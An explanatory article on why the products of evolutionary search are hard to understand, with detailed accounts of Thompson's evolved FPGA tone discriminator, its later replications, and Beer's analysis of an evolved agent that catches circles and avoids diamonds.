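# Understanding evolved neural networks, programs and simulated brains

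## Evolutionary search and what counts as understanding its products

A genetic algorithm is a computer search procedure that imitates biological evolution. It keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one on a task, and builds the next population from altered copies of the better ones. Engineers and scientists have used genetic algorithms to produce electronic circuits, computer programs, neural networks and models of nerve cells. The person running the search specifies what a good candidate should do, but not how. The winning design may therefore work well without anyone, including that person, understanding how it works. Brains pose a similar problem because natural evolution produced them without a blueprint, and researchers who model worm and fly brains face many of the same difficulties.

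Evolutionary search has two main origins, both of which Mitchell dates to the 1960s in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (1996). Ingo Rechenberg introduced "evolution strategies" to tune the numerical parameters of devices such as airfoils. John Holland, at the University of Michigan, invented genetic algorithms to study adaptation itself formally. The boundary between the two has since blurred, and many researchers use "genetic algorithm" loosely for any evolutionary algorithm.

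### The algorithm, with a worked example

A genetic algorithm encodes each candidate as a string of bits, numbers or instructions, called its genotype. A fitness function then scores each candidate. *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) describes a robot that has to cross a room to an exit in at most 100 moves. Two bits encode each move (forward, backward, left or right), so 200 bits encode a whole route. Routes that end closer to the exit have higher fitness.

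The search starts from a population of random genotypes and scores the fitness of each. It then picks parents at random, with better odds for the fitter ones (selection). With some probability, it cuts two parents at the same point and swaps the pieces (crossover). It also occasionally flips a bit in the offspring (mutation). When there are enough offspring, they replace the old population, which completes one generation. A run typically lasts 50 to 500 generations or more.

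Mitchell works through a small example by hand. The population has four genotypes, each a string of eight bits, and a string's fitness is the number of 1s it contains. Selection works like a roulette wheel on which each string's slice is proportional to its fitness, so the expected number of times a string becomes a parent is its fitness divided by the population's average fitness. The average starts at 3, so the expected number is 2 for 11101110, which has six 1s, and one third for 00100000, which has one.

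| Start | 1s | After one generation | 1s | After two generations | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00000110 | 2 | 10110000 | 3 | 10111110 | 6 |
| 11101110 | 6 | 01101110 | 5 | 01100000 | 2 |
| 00100000 | 1 | 00100000 | 1 | 01101110 | 5 |
| 00110100 | 3 | 01101110 | 5 | 01101110 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | | 3.5 | | 4.5 |

Suppose the wheel pairs 11101110 with 00110100, and 11101110 with 00100000. The first pair crosses over after the first bit, which gives 10110100 and 01101110. The second pair does not cross over, so its offspring are copies. Two mutations then change 10110100 to 10110000 and the copy of 11101110 to 01101110. Both mutations are harmful because each removes a 1. The best string in the population now has five 1s instead of six, but the average has risen from 3 to 3.5.

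Mitchell stops there, but we can add another round. Suppose the wheel pairs 10110000 with 01101110, and 01101110 with its identical copy. If the first pair crosses over in the middle, one child gets the left half 1011 and the right half 1110, which gives it six 1s, more than either parent. The other child gets the remaining halves and has only two. Crossing the identical strings changes nothing, and the average number of 1s reaches 4.5. But every string in the table ends in 0, so crossover cannot put a 1 there. Only a mutation in the last position can, and at Mitchell's rate of one flip per thousand bits, a population of four would produce one about every 250 generations.

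### Evolving a neural network, and how gradient descent differs

A neural network consists of simple units that pass numbers along connections, and the weight of each connection sets how strongly one unit affects the next. To evolve a network, an experimenter writes its weights into the genotype. The *Introduction* to the textbook *Neuroevolution*, by Risi, Tang, Ha and Miikkulainen, describes a simple version in which the experimenter makes 100 random sets of weights, tests the network with each, keeps the best 20, fills the other 80 places with mutated recombinations of those 20, and repeats the process. Kenneth Stanley, who helped invent a popular method of this kind, compares it to animal breeding in an essay for the publisher O'Reilly. If the task is to make a simulated robot walk, the first networks mostly make it flail, but one may make it limp slightly farther than the others do,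 and that network becomes a parent. More elaborate versions also mutate the wiring by adding neurons and connections.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, improves a single network. The training program compares the network's output with the right answer and calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error. This requires an error that varies smoothly with the weights. *The Basics*, a later chapter of the same textbook, explains that an evolutionary algorithm needs only a score, so it can also search over wiring diagrams, or train a network whose only reward arrives at the end of a long series of actions. But a score provides less information than a gradient, because it is one number for the whole network, while a gradient supplies a separate correction for each weight.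 Crossover is also difficult, because two networks can do the same job with quite different weights, and there is no obvious way to combine them. This is an instance of degeneracy, the fact that many sets of internal parameters give nearly the same behaviour.

For all that, the two methods are close relatives. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a single network with weights x and error U(x). At each step the program adds an independent random number, with standard deviation σ, to every weight. If the error does not rise, the program keeps the change. If the error rises by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β means less tolerance for harm. When the steps are tiny, ΔU is roughly the step multiplied by the slope of the error. Steps that go uphill then survive slightly less often than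 steps that go downhill, and the average over many of them is a steady drift:

dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∇U(x) + random noise

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise. If the program rejects every harmful mutation, the drift still points straight downhill, but its speed no longer depends on the steepness of the slope. The result is exact only as mutation size approaches zero, though Whitelam and colleagues also observed the correspondence numerically with finite mutations. It applies to a single network with fixed wiring. They note that schemes in which members of a population exchange material, or in which the wiring mutates, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

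Evolution strategies and gradient-based training can also change a network's weights very differently while producing similar scores. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained a language model of 1.5 billion parameters on an arithmetic puzzle, once with evolution strategies and once with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses gradients. The scores were 53.0% and 56.4%. GRPO left about 95% of the weights within a millionth of their old values. Evolution strategies moved most of them, and after 500 updates the total change was about a thousand times larger than with GRPO. The evolved model also lost roughly 10% on an unrelated test of an ability it already had, while the GRPO model held steady. The experiment used only 30 candidates per generation and tracked a single older ability, so those choices may partly explain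 the size of the gap. Still, when a change is spread over nearly all of a network's weights, it is harder to work out what training did.

Evolution without gradients can now be used on large networks as well as small ones. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced a variant for networks with billions of parameters that made training with large populations more than a hundred times faster.

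### Four things people mean by understanding

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording collected several criteria for understanding a system. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik proposed that understanding a system means being able to fix it when it is broken. A stricter standard, for a single part, is to describe its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them exactly enough that an artificial replacement could take over. David Marr and Tomaso Poggio distinguished levels of explanation, such as the problem a system solves and the procedure it uses to solve it.

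For evolved systems it is useful to keep four abilities apart.

- One is predicting behaviour: saying what the system will do in a given situation before it does it. Running a copy of the system and watching is a poor form of this, since anybody with the file can do it.
- Another is saying what each part does, or functional decomposition. The usual check is a lesion test, in which the experimenter disables or fixes one part and sees whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies.
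- A person may also be able to change the system on purpose with the expected result, for instance by editing a few weights so that a robot turns left where it used to turn right, and otherwise behaves as before.
- The last is knowing when the system will fail: naming in advance the inputs or surroundings in which it will stop working.

Having one of these abilities does not guarantee having another. Someone who has watched a controller for a long time may predict its behavior well without knowing what its parts do. Someone else may label most of the neurons correctly and still be surprised by the effect of editing one, because the labels left out an interaction. Failure is often the hardest to foresee, since the evidence comes from conditions that somebody thought to test. Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*, make a related distinction between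 interpretable systems, whose workings a person can follow unaided, and explainable ones, for which a person needs an aid such as a simpler approximation. This aid need only convey something important about the system, so people can lack most of the four abilities even for a system that counts as explainable.

The same issue arises when researchers copy a brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches its target's outputs without necessarily reproducing the internal dynamics that cause them, and an emulation if it matches the outputs by implementing those same dynamics at a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on somebody's diary is a simulation of the writer. It can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably make one up.

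### Reasons to expect opacity

Evolutionary search selects candidates by their scores, which usually depend only on behaviour. Such scores give a tidy circuit no advantage over a tangled one that detects a signal equally well.

The usual fitness function also doesn't favour separate parts with separate jobs. Human engineers divide a design into modules because modules are easier to build, test and repair. Networks evolved for one unchanging task seldom develop them, according to *What Neuroevolution Can Tell Us About Biological Evolution?*, another chapter of the *Neuroevolution* textbook. Modules appear when the goals keep changing but share subgoals, and also when connections are penalised. The chapter describes an experiment by Clune, Mouret and Lipson, who evolved networks to detect whether an eight-pixel "retina" showed an object on both the left and the right. They selected one group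 for accuracy alone and another for both accuracy and short wiring, though wiring length affected selection only a quarter of the time. After 25,000 generations the second group was more modular, and its modules often matched the left and right halves of the decision. Tangled wiring is therefore a default that experimenters can partly change by changing what the fitness function measures.

Evolved genotypes also carry useless material. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, studied strings of 64 bits that earned eight points for each completed block of eight 1s and nothing for a partial block. When a string completed a block, its descendants spread through the population, carrying along any 0s it had elsewhere, an effect called hitchhiking. This badly slowed the genetic algorithm, which needed 61,334 evaluations on average, against 6,179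 for a program that flipped one bit at a time and kept any flip that did not lower the score. Hitchhiking also misleads anyone who reads the genotype afterwards, because a feature that all the survivors share may do nothing. Some features are left over from an earlier stage of the search, like the human tailbone.

An evolved design can rely on any property of the medium it is tested in, including properties no engineer would have used. The standard example is an evolved chip that tells two tones apart. In software, a design can similarly rely on a bug in the simulator or a loophole in the fitness function. Zhou and colleagues point out that an optimiser optimises only the function it is given, so a high score may reflect a loophole rather than a solution to the real problem. A design that relies on a loophole fails once someone closes it, and this failure can't be predicted from the design's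 score.

### Reasons for hope

An evolved network inside a computer is still far easier to examine than a brain. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this point about language models, whose internal operations and training histories researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate, and it applies equally to evolved software. An experimenter can record every neuron at every moment, silence any combination of them, and run the same trial again. The *Neuroevolution* textbook describes a refinement of the lesion test that perturbs many elements in many combinations, then computes each element's Shapley value, a game-theory measure of how much each member contributes to a joint result. Researchers can then remove elements that contribute almost nothing, including some of the hitchhikers.

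*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers artificial networks for which researchers already have all the connections, the dynamics of every neuron, the learning rule and the complete training experience. Even with all this information, it remains an open question what it would mean to understand such a network.

The computer can also store a design's lineage, which consists of its ancestors and every mutation along the way. The textbook's introduction describes simulated hyenas that evolved to cooperate in stealing a kill from lions. Tracing their lineage showed that the ability came from a mixture of risk-taking and risk-averse ancestors, whose descendants came to gather just outside the lions' striking distance before attacking. A lineage like this shows which changes mattered and when, but it may not explain how the finished network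 produces the behaviour.

The experimenter can also repeat the run. A deterministic program repeats every step when given the same random seed, so the experimenter can return to the generation before a breakthrough and change a single mutation. Different seeds generally lead the search along different paths. A feature that appears in most of the resulting designs probably reflects something about the task, while one that appears in a single run may be an accident. Runs on physical hardware are harder to repeat exactly, because a stored seed fixes the random numbers but not the chip's temperature or the electrical noise around it.

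## An evolved chip that was never fully explained

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved the circuit that distinguishes two tones. It was the first circuit of its kind found by a search that tested every candidate on a real reconfigurable chip instead of in a simulator. Thompson described the experiment in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). He and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later explained most of how the circuit works, but not how it measures time.

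### The task and the search

The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). An FPGA is a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections depend on bits in the chip's memory, so loading new bits turns it into a different circuit. The XC6216 has 64 × 64 cells, and Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner. Each cell could compute a simple logical function of signals from its four neighbours and also pass a neighbour's signal straight through. Eighteen bits configured each cell, so the genotype was 1,800 bits long. No setting of these bits could damage the chip, so the genetic algorithm could try any of them.

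The input was a square wave, a voltage that alternates between low and high, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. The output was supposed to go to a steady 5 volts for one tone and a steady 0 volts for the other. As Davidson (1997) explained in *Creatures from primordial silicon*, in *New Scientist*, an engineer with a clock could easily tell the tones apart by counting the ticks between the peaks of the wave, because the slower tone would have ten times as many. Many people thought Thompson's task was impossible. He supplied no clock, and no components outside the chip that could serve as a timer. The chip's cells respond in under five nanoseconds, while one cycle of even the faster tone lasts 0.1 milliseconds, at least 20,000 times longer.

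The search began with 50 random genotypes. Each new generation included an unchanged copy of the best candidate. The algorithm chose parents for the other 49 by rank, and the top candidate averaged twice as many offspring as the middle one. The probability of crossover was 0.7. An average of 2.7 of each genotype's 1,800 bits mutated.

To score a candidate, the computer loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order. An integrator, a circuit that adds up a voltage over time, measured the output during each tone. The fitness function was:

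fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ Σ(t in S₁) iₜ − k₂ Σ(t in S₁₀) iₜ |

Here iₜ is the integrator's reading at the end of tone t, S₁ is the set of five 1 kHz tones, and S₁₀ is the set of five 10 kHz tones. The constants are k₁ = 1/30730.746 and k₂ = 1/30527.973. The computer totals the readings for each frequency, scales each total by its constant, takes the absolute difference, and divides by ten. A circuit scores well if its average output voltage differs greatly between the two frequencies, whichever gives the higher voltage.

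The odd-looking constants kept the search from getting stuck on circuits that merely connect the input to the output. Such circuits can't tell the tones apart, but when both constants were 1, small frequency-dependent effects in the integrator gave them a positive score. Thompson therefore used measurements to set the constants so that these circuits would score zero. He had also tried a cruder score based only on whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. Those runs failed, and he concluded that the score has to reward very small improvements.

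Testing 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations required 250,000 tests. At five seconds each, these took about 14.5 days. This fits Thompson's figure of two to three weeks for the whole experiment, which also included some time for saving data.

### From a constant voltage to a working detector

An oscilloscope showed the output of the best circuit throughout the run.

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
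|---|---|---|
| 0 | constant 5 V | constant 5 V |
| 220 | roughly a copy of the input | roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | high, with occasional low pulses | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | almost steadily high | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | mostly high, with strange waveforms | mostly low, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | low | high, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | low, apart from rare spikes | high, apart from rare spikes |
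| 4,100 | steady 0 V | steady 5 V |

Nothing visible changed after generation 4,100, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. Somewhere between generations 1,400 and 2,800, the high and low outputs swapped places, which did not affect fitness because the formula ignores the sign of the difference. The 50 genotypes had become very similar before fitness began to rise, so the progress did not come from combining very different designs, contrary to the conventional account of genetic algorithms.

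The intermediate waveforms show that the cells were not working as ordinary logic gates. A cell is a group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that the output usually ends up at one of two extremes, which digital designers treat as 0 and 1. By generation 220, the output contained oscillations faster than the chip can switch between 0 and 1. Thompson wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd" to a digital designer.

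### Clamping the cells

Thompson first removed from the circuit diagram every cell and wire with no connected path to the output, which left about half of them. A cell can lie on such a path and still do nothing, so he then ran a lesion test. A program picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and measured the circuit's fitness. If fitness fell, the program removed the clamp. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and picked another cell. The program gradually built up a large set of cells that the circuit could do without.

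The procedure missed the influence of some cells in the top-left corner. Clamping any one of them made no measurable difference, even though these tests lasted longer than the ones during evolution, but the damage was obvious once the program had clamped them all. Thompson had to check these cells by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time in case a clamp caused a rare spike.

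The working circuit used 32 cells. Some of its cells, shaded grey in Thompson's diagram, had no connected path to the output, yet clamping them made the circuit perform worse. Thompson thought they probably affected their immediate neighbours, perhaps through the shared power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

Popular accounts have presented these guesses as findings. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) gives "magnetic flux" as the most likely cause of the effect and states that disabling any one of five unconnected cells stopped the chip from telling the tones apart. None of Thompson's measurements identified a magnetic effect. Clamping one of the grey cells in the top-left corner caused only stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Only the bottom-right grey cell was critical, and two working connections also ran through it. The article's total of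 37 cells probably comes from Davidson, who described 32 essential cells and "a further five".

### Inside the circuit

In 1997 Thompson told Davidson, "I don't have the faintest idea how it works." He suspected that the feedback loops produced delayed copies of the signal, which interfered with the original, but the analysis he published with Layzell in 1999 pointed to a stranger explanation.

Thompson and Layzell warned that an evolved circuit may have no functional decomposition to find. They also saw little point in just watching it do its job. The search had selected the circuit for that behaviour, so the behaviour mainly reflects the specification. An analyst has to look inside, or put the circuit in abnormal conditions. They listed several tactics:

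- Probe internal signals, vary the input, temperature or supply voltage, or replace parts of the circuit. A probe can itself disturb what it measures.
- Apply mathematics to the whole circuit, or to any parts that are simple enough.
- Simulate the circuit, if only to learn how far it depends on properties that the simulation lacks.
- Rebuild it from separate components, whose signals are easier to reach.
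- Monitor power consumption, which reflects how fast the voltages inside the chip are changing.
- Use a radio receiver to pick up emissions from rapidly changing signals.
- Trace the lineage back to the ancestor in which the behaviour first appeared.
- Compare the winner with slightly different circuits that also scored well.

They began by provisionally treating the cells as ordinary logic gates, which gave them a circuit diagram in three parts, A, B and C. Each cycle of the input contains one high pulse, which lasts 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz. When the pulse starts, gates such as AND and OR break the feedback loops in parts A and B, because one input to such a gate can fix its output regardless of the other. Every gate in A and B settles to a constant value within 20 nanoseconds and keeps it until the pulse ends. Part C, which supplies the circuit's output,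 is a loop that holds its value steady by feeding it back to itself.

The output changes only after a pulse ends, and a single pulse is enough to set it. Within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end, the output is high if the pulse was short and low if it was long. The length of the gaps between pulses makes no difference, provided they last at least 200 nanoseconds. The circuit is inactive for all but the first instant of the pulse, yet its output afterwards depends on how long the pulse lasted.

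Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They routed internal signals to an external pin one at a time. This sometimes broke the circuit, but they observed at least one signal from every feedback loop while the circuit still worked, and none showed activity during a pulse. They also built a detector out of two spare cells in case very brief spikes were circulating unseen, and it registered nothing.

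Two copies of the circuit failed to discriminate between the tones. One was a software simulation, which failed however much its delays and stray capacitances were varied. The other was built from separate chips and imitated the way the FPGA implements its gates and the relative delays between them. Both copies went quiet during a pulse, as the original did, but the original's ability to distinguish long pulses from short ones seems to depend on a physical property of the FPGA that the logic diagram omits.

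The first of the chip's ancestors to respond to frequency at all was a simpler case. Its output stayed low during a pulse and then oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two had identical logic diagrams, and the mutations between them had changed only things like the source of an input that a cell did not use, which in theory should have had no effect.

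Part A of the final circuit contains similar oscillations. When a pulse ends, A starts to oscillate in one of two ways, and B and C use the difference during the first 100 nanoseconds to set a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood this stage well enough to reproduce it in simulation. It depends on precise delays along the connections from A to B and C. Every grey cell lies beside one of these connections or forms part of one, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells on the chip. The grey cells therefore fine-tune the delays, but how they physically do so remains uncertain.

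No one yet knows what starts A in one state or the other. Thompson and Layzell ruled out circuit activity, the slow heating of the chip by its own current, and metastability, in which a gate stays between 0 and 1 for a while. Their best guess, which they could not confirm, was that an unidentified stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, so that the charge left at the end depends on the pulse's length.

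People had worried about reliability from the start. Inman Harvey, who headed the Sussex centre where Thompson worked, asked in Davidson's article who would guarantee a safety-critical component that nobody understood. The Swiss engineer Pierre Marchal replied that nobody tests every possibility inside an ordinary microprocessor either, and both men thought exhaustive testing was the answer. But even a simple circuit with feedback can behave normally for a long time and then suddenly change, and a five-second fitness test will not catch this. Thompson and Layzell's analysis indicates that such a change is very unlikely here, because every pulse resets the circuit to the same stable logic state. Their argument doesn't depend on identifying the timing effect, but ageing remains a concern because nobody can predict how an unidentified effect will drift as the chip gets older.

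### Heat, cold and other pieces of silicon

During evolution, the chip's case was at about 31 ± 5°C. At that temperature, the final circuit's output was a steady 5 volts for any input above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any input below 1.6 kHz. For inputs between those frequencies, it pulsed rapidly between 0 and 5 volts. Both test tones were well outside that frequency range, and the circuit also handled frequencies that weren't used during evolution.

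Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. Changing the temperature shifted the boundary between the frequencies. In the heat, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts a small fraction of the time, and in the cold, the output for the 1 kHz tone rose to 5 volts a small fraction of the time. The temperature conditions in the lab covered a range of 10°C, and outside that range the circuit became gradually less reliable instead of failing outright. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by researchers in the field, describes the circuit as working only in the specific temperature conditions in the lab, which is roughly right.

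Moving the circuit to different silicon had similar effects. When Thompson loaded the final population into another 10 × 10 region of the same chip, the previously best circuit's fitness fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit also performed worse on a different chip of the same model. Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit could score well only by working on all of them.

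An evolved circuit can also depend on things outside the chip. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who set out to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. One result was a radio receiver that relied on electromagnetic interference, which a simulator would probably have left out. A fitness function that measures only the output can't distinguish a wave the circuit generates from one it picks up.

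### Repeating the experiment on modern chips

Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series soon after Thompson's experiment. Its configuration format had been public, but manufacturers kept the formats of later FPGAs secret, so experimenters no longer knew what each bit did. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, argue that this halted the work, although others attribute the halt to slow tests and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. The work became possible again after engineers decoded the format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40.

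Whitley and colleagues used this chip to evolve a circuit that produces pulses at a chosen rate, and loaded the result onto three more chips of the same model. On two, it produced no output, and on the third it ran at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero. Normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. This circuit was much more fragile than Thompson's, though it was less reliable to begin with, since its frequency strayed from the target by as much as 100 Hz even under normal conditions.

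In *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022), Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan of Leipzig University repeated Thompson's tone experiment on an iCE40 chip and evolved a working tone discriminator. Their system could reconfigure the chip at over 130 times the rate of previous approaches. Speed matters because one experiment can require 250,000 reconfigurations, as Thompson's did. In *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs* (2022), the same researchers shortened the configuration files enough to save more than 11 hours on an experiment of that size. The replication shows that tone discriminators can evolve on more than one chip model. It does not establish how Thompson's circuit measured time, because a new circuit on different hardware may use a different effect.

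Thompson later worked on circuits that are easier to move and analyse. In *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*, Garvie, Flascher and colleagues (2020), including Thompson, describe evolving circuits on a chip of configurable transistors. The circuits steered a small robot towards a visual target using a deliberately poor camera. In some experiments the team required a circuit to work in several areas of the chip, which discourages reliance on the quirks of any one area. They also developed a method of analysis that gave some insight into how the circuits worked.

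Other researchers avoid the problem by keeping to digital logic. *Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026) cites Thompson's experiment but replaces the evolutionary search with a trained neural network that configures the circuit. The circuit's gates settle into ordinary Boolean functions, so engineers can use formal verification to prove mathematically that it meets its specification. Such a proof assumes that the hardware implements the logic faithfully. Thompson's circuit violates that assumption, since a simulation of its logic cannot tell the two tones apart.

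## Small evolved agents and the analysis of their networks

Unlike Thompson's chip, a network simulated on a computer has no hidden physical properties. The experimenter wrote all the equations and only has to explain why the evolved numbers in them work. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Randall Beer analysed in great detail a network that controls a simulated agent, which catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds. The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, called the analysis "a tour de force of detailed dynamical modeling".

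### An agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds

The agent is a disc 30 units wide that slides left and right along the floor while objects fall towards it one at a time. The objects are circles 30 units across and diamonds with sides of 30 units, which measure about 42.4 units from corner to corner. Seven rays fan out above the agent over an angle of 30 degrees. When an object crosses a ray, the matching sensory neuron receives an input that grows as the object gets closer.

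A continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN), a network with feedback whose neurons change smoothly over time, controls the agent. Each neuron i obeys the equation:

τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ

- sᵢ is the neuron's state, loosely comparable to the voltage of a nerve cell, and dsᵢ/dt is the rate at which it changes.
- τᵢ is the time constant. The larger it is, the more slowly the neuron responds.
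- wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. Positive values excite and negative values inhibit.
- σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into an output between 0 and 1.
- θⱼ is the bias, which shifts the level at which neuron j switches on, and gⱼ is the gain, which sets how abruptly it does so.
- Iᵢ is the input from outside the network, which only sensory neurons receive.

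The sum runs over all the neurons that connect to neuron i. The neuron's state always moves towards a target, the sum plus the outside input. If the target stays constant, the state covers about 63% of the remaining distance in each period of length τᵢ. A neuron with a large τᵢ therefore keeps responding for a while after an input ends.

The network has 14 neurons. The seven sensory neurons connect to five inner neurons, or interneurons, which connect to one another and to themselves. The interneurons connect to two motor neurons, and the agent's speed is proportional to the difference between the two motor outputs. Beer made the left and right halves of the network mirror images, which left 47 numbers for the search to set.

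To score a candidate, the program dropped objects from 24 evenly spaced starting positions:

fitness = (1/24) Σ pᵢ, where pᵢ = 1 − |dᵢ| for a circle and pᵢ = |dᵢ| for a diamond

Here dᵢ is the horizontal distance between the agent and the object when the object reaches the agent's height, scaled so that a perfect score is 1. Beer ran 14 experiments with different random seeds and small variations in procedure, and seven of them produced agents that averaged over 90%. The best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 trials after 80 generations, and 97.08% on 10,000 trials with random starting positions.

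The agent's failures are concentrated at a few starting positions. It often misses circles that start in two bands between the positions tested in the 24 trials, so these misses did not affect its score during the search. It also does badly with objects that start almost directly overhead. It cannot avoid catching a diamond that starts exactly overhead, because both halves of its network receive the same signals and nothing can push it to one side.

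### What the agent responds to

Before analysing the network, Beer studied the agent's behaviour much as a psychologist would study an animal's. The agent first centres any object in its field of view, then sweeps back and forth beneath it. If the object is a circle, the sweeps shrink until the agent stays directly below it. If the object is a diamond, the agent starts with similar movements, but pauses where it would otherwise turn back a second time, and then moves away.

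Beer then tested the agent on blends of a circle (α = 0) and a diamond (α = 1), which the search had never used. The agent caught most shapes below about α = 0.3 and avoided most of those above it. But it also caught many shapes near α = 0.85, even though these were almost diamonds.

The circle fits exactly inside the diamond, so the two shapes differ only in the diamond's four corners, and the agent's rays can reach three of them. Beer tested all eight combinations of these three corners. Either side corner alone was enough to make the agent move away, while the bottom corner made very little difference. The agent was mainly sorting objects by width. Ellipses, wedges and even horizontal lines gave similar results, with the boundary at a width of about 33 and the odd peak at about 40.

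Establishing when the agent commits to a decision was harder. Beer swapped a falling circle for a diamond, or the reverse, and varied the timing of the swap. As the swap came later, the agent's final response switched several times between the one suited to the original shape and the one suited to the new shape. He concluded that the agent reaches a stable decision only when it has almost finished acting on it.

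### Explaining the behaviour at three levels

Beer began with the whole system of network, body and falling object. It has 16 variables: the states of the 14 neurons and the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent. Sixteen dimensions are too many to picture, so he plotted a few variables at a time. The clearest plots combined the object's two coordinates with the output of interneuron 9.

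In these plots, the 24 trials form two bundles of curves that wind around each other as the object falls. With a circle, the bundles cross three times and merge at their fourth meeting, which leaves the agent directly underneath. With wider objects, the bundles cross earlier, so they miss the fourth meeting and spread apart, and the agent avoids the object. Near α = 0.8, they begin to collide at the third crossing instead, which produces the odd peak.

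If this account was right, even wider objects should produce collisions at the second crossing and then at the first. Beer tested diamonds up to 100 units wide and found both. The agent's tendency to catch them rose between widths of about 47.7 and 54.5, and again from about 59. He had therefore predicted mistakes on objects much wider than any the agent had evolved with, a rare example of knowing in advance when an evolved system will fail.

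This account describes a pattern but does not explain what produces it. Beer next analysed the agent separately from its environment. He imagined an object held still at each point in the agent's field of view, and calculated how fast the agent would move once its neurons had settled. The resulting map had three main kinds of region, where the agent moves to centre the object, moves away from it, or stays still.

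In an actual trial the neurons have no time to settle, because the object keeps falling and the agent keeps moving. Beer called the resulting lag "neuronal inertia". It carries the agent past the centre into a region of the map where its movement reverses, which produces the sweeping. When he shortened the interneurons' time constants, the agent became much worse at telling the shapes apart. A circle ends up in a still region in the middle of the map, where the agent has neither the input nor the inertia to move on. The avoidance regions for a diamond are larger and extend higher, so they drive the agent away before the diamond reaches the still region.

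Beer also used the map to calculate where the extra peaks should begin. If x and y are the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent, a ray of slope mᵢ just touches a side corner of a diamond of width w when y = mᵢ(x ± w/2). The top of the still region is where two of these lines meet, at x = 0 and y = m₆w/2, so its height is proportional to the object's width. For an object 30 units wide, the fourth crossing is about 13.6 units below the top. Beer solved for the widths that would put each of the earlier crossings at the same depth, and the peaks began close to those widths.

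The same map explains many of the agent's errors. A circle that starts in one of the bad bands reaches the still region when the neurons are out of step and leaves it before they can settle. The map also correctly predicts that the agent avoids any object that starts far enough to one side.

Beer's third level of analysis was the neurons. Interneuron 10 is usually off. Removing it lowered the score for diamonds slightly, from 99.38% to 99.18%, but lowered the score for circles from 95.08% to 88.77%. Beer considered this small enough to leave the neuron out of the rest of his analysis, so his explanation omits a neuron whose removal lowers the circle score by about six points.

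The other four interneurons form two mirror-image pairs, 8 with 12 and 9 with 11. The sensory neurons excite and inhibit them in different combinations, but inhibition dominates when an object covers the middle five rays or all seven. This silences all four and creates the still region.

Interneuron 9 drives the sweeps from left to right. In the last sweep before a catch, interneuron 12 becomes active and inhibits interneuron 9, which ends the sweep early. Beer predicted that cutting the connection from 12 to 9 just as the circle entered the still region would make the agent overshoot. When he cut it, the agent avoided circles it would normally have caught. This is a more demanding lesion test than Thompson's clamping of cells, because Beer specified the connection, the moment and the resulting mistake in advance.

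### Looking for a circle detector

The interneurons switch on several times during trials with both shapes, and their effect depends on where the object is and what the rest of the network is doing. Beer found no neuron that switches on only for circles, and none that measures width.

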